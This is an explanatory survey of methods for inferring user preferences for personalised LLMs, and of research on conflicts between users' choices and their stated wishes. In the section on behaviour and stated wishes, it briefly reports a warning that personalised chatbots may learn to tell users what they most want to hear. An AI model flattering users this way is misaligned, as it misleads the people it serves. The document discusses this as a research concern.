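An LLM can describe the user in its own words instead of choosing from a list. But it may invent a convincing reason for any choice the user makes, so SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, tests its explanations on choices the user has already made.

SynthesizeMe first gives the LLM a prompt and two answers from the user's history, without showing which answer the user chose. The LLM speculates about what this person might like and picks an answer. If it picks wrongly, SynthesizeMe discards its explanation. For the heat-pump question, the LLM might reason that someone asking how a device works wants the full physics, and pick the long answer. Ines chose the short one, so SynthesizeMe would discard that explanation.

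The correct guesses then face a second check. SynthesizeMe repeats the process ten times with different samples of the user's choices, which gives up to ten sets of explanations. It uses each set to predict other choices by the same user and keeps the set that predicts best. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards and rejects the explanations that help, but the formula beside it keeps the best set.)

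Next, an LLM condenses the surviving explanations into a persona. SynthesizeMe then repeats the guessing ten more times with the persona in the prompt, to find the past choices that work best as examples. The final prompt contains the persona and those examples.

These checks are weaker than they sound. With only two answers to pick from, a worthless explanation survives the first check half the time. The second check relies on very few choices, because a user with 15 pairs has only about three left over for it. If ten sets of explanations were all worthless and their guesses were independent, there would still be a 74% chance that at least one set got all three right:

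1 − (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ = 0.74

The personas also tend to be bland. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the personas of Chatbot Arena users by theme, 93 fitted "analytical depth" and 73 fitted "accuracy and precision", while only eight fitted "humor and playfulness". Knowing that a user wants accuracy does little to distinguish them from other users.

The selected examples seem to contribute most to the judge's score. With Llama 3.3 70B on Chatbot Arena, the judge scored 61.97% with the examples, whether or not the persona was added, but only 53.70% with the persona alone. A past choice includes the wording, layout and length of both answers, and most of this is lost when an LLM sums up the user in a paragraph.

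SynthesizeMe's prompts are plain text, so they work with other models. Prompts that Ryan and colleagues created with Llama 3.2 3B even improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. But SynthesizeMe can't learn from comments alone, because it checks its guesses about a user's preferences against the user's choices between pairs of answers.

### Training a model to infer preferences

SynthesizeMe searches for good explanations one user at a time, without training the LLM that writes them. AlignXplore instead trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, to turn four comparison pairs into a description of the user.

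In the first stage of AlignXplore's training, a stronger LLM writes reasoning and preference descriptions for 3,980 AlignX examples. The developers keep only the descriptions that lead a judge to pick the right reply from a new pair, and the model learns to imitate them.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 7,000 examples. AlignXplore writes four descriptions of the same user, and each earns a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the right reply and 0 if it does not. Training then compares the four:

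advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If only one of the four descriptions succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so AlignXplore becomes more likely to write descriptions like the successful one. If all four succeed or all four fail, the comparison provides no training signal. Accuracy was 65.33% with both training stages, 61.80% without reinforcement learning and 62.80% without the imitation stage.

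The table shows how well different descriptions worked on 3,000 AlignX test cases. Each model read four comparison pairs and wrote a description, which a judge then used to pick one of two new replies. The reference description states the preferences that AlignX counts as correct. The last column gives the alignment accuracy of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Alignment accuracy |
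|---|---|---|---|
| The four raw pairs | 50.33 | 50.12 | 48.13 |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B | 56.33 | 58.15 | 48.53 |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.63 | 59.61 | 48.60 |
| Description by AlignXplore | 65.33 | 67.59 | 49.30 |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47 | 74.00 | 50.65 |
| Reference description | 64.63 | 78.97 | 53.03 |

With the 7B judge, AlignXplore's descriptions raised accuracy by 15 points over the raw pairs, so the pairs contained useful information that the judge had failed to extract. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer example. It performed at chance when it judged from the raw pairs, but it was right 74.00% of the time when it first wrote a description from such pairs and then judged with that description. This was five points less than with the reference description.

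The ability to reason from examples therefore seems to be a large part of the bottleneck. Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner test because it can run with or without extended reasoning. With the 7B judge, its descriptions scored 57.60% when it wrote them directly and 65.03% when it reasoned first. But long reasoning is not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons at length, yet its descriptions were barely better than those of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B until training turned it into AlignXplore.

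A description's score also depends on the judge's ability. Replacing the 7B judge with DeepSeek-R1 raised the score of the same reference description by 14 points. AlignXplore appears to beat the reference with the 7B judge, probably because its descriptions were easier for that judge to use, since DeepSeek-R1 did 11 points better with the reference than with AlignXplore's descriptions.

The reference describes the test pair more than a person, so even 74.00% does not mean that four choices reveal nearly everything about a user. The developers also swapped the preferred and rejected replies throughout the histories and test pairs. This should have made little difference, since Li and colleagues had chosen the preferred replies at random. But accuracy with DeepSeek-R1's descriptions and the 7B judge fell from 70.47% to 61.53%, while AlignXplore's fell only to 62.13%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's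 lead may therefore come from a quirk in the data.

The judges' scores are not comparable with the 58–60% that Li and colleagues reported for behaviour on AlignX, because they measured alignment accuracy in models they had trained to use the histories. The untrained model in the table stayed close to 50% alignment accuracy with almost every description, including the ones that helped it most as a judge. A model can evidently recognise which reply suits a user without becoming more likely to write it. AlignXplore's descriptions still improved new answers somewhat. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote answers for AlignX users, GPT-4 preferred answers based on AlignXplore's descriptions to those based on descriptions by Qwen2.5-7B in 63% of comparisons.

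### Comparison pairs or the user's own text?

AlignXplore's developers repeated the test with users' comments in place of comparison pairs. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent.

| What the judge received | From pairs | From comments |
|---|---|---|
| The raw history | 50.33 | 52.17 |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B | 56.33 | 57.57 |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.63 | 58.30 |
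| Description by AlignXplore | 65.33 | 61.97 |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47 | 61.97 |
| Reference description | 64.63 | 69.87 |

Both of the better models did worse with comments, AlignXplore by 3.4 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 8.5. AlignXplore was trained only on pairs, which may explain part of its drop, but DeepSeek-R1 had no such training and dropped more.

The last row shows why these differences should not be read too precisely. The reference description does not depend on the user's history, yet its score rose by 5.2 points, so something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the test cases. If the cases in the comments test were easier, using comments lowers scores by more than the table shows. Compared with the reference, AlignXplore went from 0.7 points ahead to 7.9 points behind, and DeepSeek-R1 from 5.8 points ahead to 7.9 behind.

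The weaker models gained about a point from comments, probably because they hardly used the rejected replies. Comparing two replies to work out what a user disliked takes more skill than noticing that a comment is sarcastic. A rejected reply is therefore most useful to a model that can reason about it. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy with AlignXplore+ fell by 11 points when they removed the rejected replies from AlignX histories.

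### Summaries that other models can use

POPI, Chen and colleagues' method, also uses reinforcement learning, but without a judge. An LLM writes eight summaries of a user, and each receives a higher reward the more it shifts the answering model's probabilities towards the preferred answer. Training also penalises summaries that differ too much from the LLM's original way of writing, which helps keep them readable. The answering model does not change during this stage, but developers can train it afterwards to use the summaries better.

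AlignXplore tested a similar reward and got 61.67% instead of 65.33%. It notes that the probability of an answer also depends on its length and fluency, which makes the reward noisy. POPI also did poorly on AlignX, where an untrained answering model scored about 50% with POPI's summaries of users' behaviour. POPI did much better when users differed in one or two obvious ways.

On ELIX, training shortened the average summary from 536 tokens to 53 and raised the alignment accuracy of an unchanged Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 56% to 71%. Before training, the summaries were much the same for everyone. After training, one recommended "child-centric language and simple definitions", and another recommended technical accuracy and jargon. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained LLM to write short summaries, accuracy stayed at 56%, so brevity alone did not cause the improvement.

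They then gave the summaries to eight other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o compared each model's personalised answers with answers the same model wrote without user information. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the personalised answer, averaged over the eight models. A figure below 50% means that personalisation made the answers worse.

| Dataset | Raw history (%) | Summary before training (%) | POPI summary (%) |
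|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 63.11 | 55.79 | 70.77 |
| Review | 62.92 | 54.26 | 79.88 |
| Roleplay | 43.02 | 47.60 | 52.61 |

A trained 3B model can thus write summaries that help much larger models, which no hidden vector can do. The summaries help on average, but they sometimes make results worse. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 won 79% of comparisons with the raw history and 71% with POPI's summary, perhaps because it could use details the summary left out. On Roleplay, the summaries lowered Claude Sonnet 4's win rate to 38%.

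Liu and colleagues designed AlignXplore+ to write more complete summaries of users. To create each training example, an LLM writes several summaries of one user, each aimed at predicting a different later choice, without seeing what the user chose. They discard the summaries that fail to predict the choice and have an LLM merge the rest. They keep the merged summary only if it correctly predicts most of the later choices. They trained AlignXplore+ on 540,000 such examples, drawn from AlignX, Amazon book purchases and MIND, a dataset of news clicks.

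Reinforcement learning then uses 112,000 examples that are neither too easy nor too hard. The reward is the probability that a judge assigns to the user's real choice, so a summary that leads to a probability of 90% earns more than one that leads to 60%. Early summaries can also earn a bonus if later updates built on them predict the user's choices well. The aim is a profile that the system can keep revising without going back to the full history. On AlignX, revising a summary this way reached 73.67% accuracy, close to the 75.03% that AlignXplore+ reached by reading the whole history at once.

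The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the same judge, Qwen3-8B, when given three different inputs. Only AlignX and MIND were part of AlignXplore+'s training.

| Dataset | Raw history | Summary by untrained Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX | 59.63 | 62.73 | 75.03 |
| MIND (news) | 63.03 | 66.10 | 71.36 |
| P-Soups, informativeness | 46.84 | 75.08 | 78.07 |
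| P-Soups, style | 42.33 | 87.50 | 86.33 |
| P-Soups, expertise | 38.33 | 83.50 | 82.50 |
| PersonaMem (conversations) | 61.40 | 54.36 | 58.08 |
| MovieLens (films) | 88.57 | 75.13 | 75.80 |

On P-Soups, nearly all of the benefit comes from writing a summary, even without AlignXplore+'s training. Qwen3-8B scored below chance when given the raw choices and 75–88% when given its own summaries. AlignXplore+'s training raised the score by three points on informativeness and lowered it by one point on each of the other dimensions. The training made a large difference only on AlignX and, to a lesser extent, MIND. It probably taught the model more about those two datasets than about inferring preferences in general.

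The last two rows show that summarising a user's history can lose useful information. On MovieLens, the judge picked the right film in 88.57% of cases when given a list of films the user had watched, but in only 75.80% when given AlignXplore+'s summary of that list. A summary such as "enjoys science fiction" may be accurate but omit that the user has seen the first two films of a trilogy. Accuracy also falls on PersonaMem, though by less. A remark from an old conversation can answer a question there that a general preference would not. A system can limit this loss by keeping some of the original evidence beside the description, as SynthesizeMe does with its selected choices.

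## What if behaviour and stated wishes disagree?

Most scores for these methods measure how well a system predicts what users will choose. Suppose Ines asks for brief answers with sources but, when shown two answers, keeps picking the long, friendly one without sources. A reward model that learns this habit will have high pairwise accuracy, but that score doesn't measure whether she would endorse her choices if she stopped to think about them.

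The disagreement matters most when an answer is pleasant to read but bad for the user. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised chatbots may learn to tell people what they most want to hear. If a user always prefers the answer that agrees with them, a model that predicts this will correctly identify the preferred answer in every pair, even when the user is mistaken.

### Does a choice reveal a preference?

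In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people prefer from what they buy, without asking them, an approach now known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. The shopper must be consistent, and not buy y on another day when x is affordable. Reward models trained on choices rely on much the same idea, although the Bradley-Terry formula allows for some inconsistency.

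Amartya Sen, another economist, objected in the 1970s that a choice need not express a preference. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small apple. But the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of good manners, and would still have preferred the large one.

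Ines might likewise choose an answer with sources because she thinks engineers should check things, even though she never opens the links. That choice reveals a principle she may well endorse, but it is a poor predictor of what she will read.

### One choice, two opposite goals

People also make mistakes, so anyone who infers goals from behaviour must work out which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each outcome is for the person, and a "planner" p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

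p(R) = π

An observer sees only the user's policy π, meaning how they behave. For any reward function, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) produces exactly that behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no goal. If Ines picks a long answer over a short one, she may prefer long answers, or she may prefer short ones and choose badly.

| Her goal | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
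| Long answers (long = 1, short = −1) | Picks the answer that serves her goal best | Long |
| Short answers (long = −1, short = 1) | Picks the answer that serves her goal worst | Long |

The second row sounds absurd as a general account of a person, but a milder version is familiar. Ines may want short answers because she has work to do, but get drawn into reading long ones whenever she sees them.

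This problem is worse than the ambiguity of a single choice. A well-chosen second comparison can show whether Ines cared about length or bluntness, but no comparison can distinguish between the two rows of the table, because both always predict the same choice. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, the person's goals remain undetermined.

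Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. An even less helpful explanation, that Ines has no goals and just behaves as she does, is among the shortest. A realistic account would be longer because it must specify how strongly each bias affects her. That last claim rests on an argument rather than a proof, and the measure depends somewhat on the programming language.

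People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Reward models contain such assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random, so if Ines gives in to long answers 80% of the time, it counts this as a preference for long answers.

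Asking a user what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions. If she asks for brief answers, her request is also behaviour, and to infer her preference from it, a system has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is sensible, but her behaviour can't prove it.

### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when a system mistakes impulses for preferences. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

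The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". If an item, such as a post or video, appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, based on what a visit is worth on average. For a user who does visit, the averages are

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

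net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

After each item, q is the chance that system 2 is still interested, and p is the chance that an item tempts system 1 to continue. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to the user. W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the time spent scrolling after that.

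Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as users will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, but not tempting | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

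Visits last ten items in both of the last two rows, but the user gains nothing overall in one and twice as much as at the start in the other. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish these cases. If it makes the content any more tempting than in the fourth row, the user stops coming. Its records show a steady rise in use, then a collapse without warning.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed is not the cause of the problem. They also don't treat every temptation as harmful. In another example, more tempting content is also more valuable, and use and benefit rise together, but only up to a point.

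Kleinberg and colleagues can conclude that the user loses out in their model only because they count system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Most people would probably accept it for crisps, but it is less obvious for someone who plans to study every evening but talks to friends instead and enjoys it.

Choosing between two answers side by side is more deliberate than scrolling, so this problem may affect comparison pairs less. A chatbot that learned from the length of its conversations would fit the model much more closely.

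### What people wanted from their Twitter feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a feed built from behaviour with what the same people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. For comparison, the researchers took the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

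Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets contained more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling worse about them.

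Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So greater use was associated with political tweets that people said they wanted less, although for tweets in general, use and stated preferences agreed weakly.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Following people's stated wishes can therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed, and it is unclear whether they would endorse that after further thought.

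The study has some limits as a test of personalisation. It compared the output of Twitter's algorithm with people's wishes, but did not measure what each participant clicked on. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. Participants also rated every tweet in a survey, which is an unusual way to read Twitter.

### Choices and instructions from the same people

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, collected both kinds of evidence from 267 people. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and the agents' decisions could affect their pay. The participants then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

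| What Claude received | New choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65 |
| The participant's instructions | 71 |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74 |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73 |

Two choices predicted preferences as well as the written instructions did, provided the choices were not too easy. Instructions written by Claude did nearly as well as the choices, so text can evidently hold the information, but participants struggled to write it down. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants often didn't know which worked better for them. When one source was better, only 56% picked it for an agent to use, which is not significantly better than guessing.

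The advantage of choices was largest for people whose decisions broke the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so the theory requires the same preference in each. An agent that copies this pattern will score well whether the pattern is a mistake or a real taste for certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to such problems, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

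The comparison also favours choices because Ellis and Huang scored both sources on how well each predicted more choices of the same kind. Some participants may have written how they thought they ought to choose and then chosen differently. Their instructions would score badly even if they described exactly what the participants would endorse.

When an agent received both instructions and a record of earlier choices, which one it followed in a conflict depended on the model. When the two led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suspect that differences in training explain this. If a developer puts both in the prompt without specifying which takes priority, the result will therefore vary with the model used.

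### Can people report what they want?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic case against self-reports, reviews evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their decisions. In its best-known experiment, people judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They gave other reasons for their choice, and nobody mentioned position. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered.

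In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a related experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

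The experiment suggests that many people aren't strongly attached to such choices, and that an explanation given afterwards may have little to do with the choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps but not bothered to object, since 40% showed some awareness of them.

Pairwise accuracy may not reveal the damage from unreliable choices either. When Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of a reward model's training pairs, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers for a small DeBERTa model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

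Other evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stockings experiment misidentifies what introspection should be able to detect. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine qualities, then report how much each quality had mattered to them. The reports correlated with the weights that best explained their choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they were not merely inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

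The difference is partly due to the tasks. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of the qualities that could matter, whereas people judging stockings had to discover that position had influenced them. A chatbot answer comes with no such list. But a system that asks Ines whether she wants short answers doesn't need her to explain any past decision. She could be right about what she wants next time even if she is wrong about why she chose the heat-pump answer.

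The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. For example, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. They focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and more on the amount when they set a price. If the question helps to create the answer, the person may have had no earlier preference to report.

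In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues use this idea to argue for learning from behaviour. But a choice also depends on how the options are presented. Ines might pick a long answer over a short one when she sees them side by side, because the long one looks more thorough, and still be happier with short answers when she sees only one at a time.

### Do wishes and choices match on PRISM?

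PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they rated any answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tested whether those priorities were reflected in the ratings of 1,396 participants. The first test measured each quality from the text of the answers. By this measure, people who gave a quality a higher priority did not reward it noticeably more in their ratings.

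In a second test, by contrast, participants who put more weight on a quality gave higher ratings to LLMs that other participants had found strong in that quality. The first test had probably measured some of the qualities badly. For instance, it measured how informative an answer was by counting numbers and capitalised words, and these counts were almost unrelated to how factual participants found the answer. Poor measures like this may explain some of the apparent conflict between stated wishes and behaviour.

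Requests about length were easier to check. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations favoured long answers less in their ratings, but this effect was modest compared with the general preference for longer answers. By the study's estimates, someone who made such a request in one conversation out of five would still rate an answer about four points higher, on a 100-point scale, for each extra standard deviation of length. These ratings need not contradict the request, because the person may have wanted only that one answer to be shorter.

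These links barely helped to predict choices. Adding participants' written feedback from other conversations raised pairwise accuracy by 0.13 points, and adding their stated priorities did not detectably improve it.

The match test by Ryan and colleagues started instead with personas inferred from choices and checked them against users' stated wishes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, personas by Llama 3.3 70B matched the right user's wishes 56.1% of the time and a random user's 46–47% of the time. Personas by Llama 3.1 8B matched the right user's wishes 50.2% of the time, and those by Llama 3.2 3B only 26.5%. Only the 70B model's lead over random pairings was statistically significant.

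That lead is small in practice. If a persona is equally likely to belong to Ines or to a stranger, learning that it matches her stated wishes raises the chance that it is hers from 50% to about 55%. One reason is that a bland persona will match almost anyone.

The cases without a match are harder to interpret. The LLM may have misread the user's choices, the user may have left something out of their one- or two-sentence statement, or the user's choices may really differ from their stated wishes. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts don't show which explanation is correct. Researchers could learn more by showing users the persona beside their own statement and asking which one they would want a chatbot to follow.
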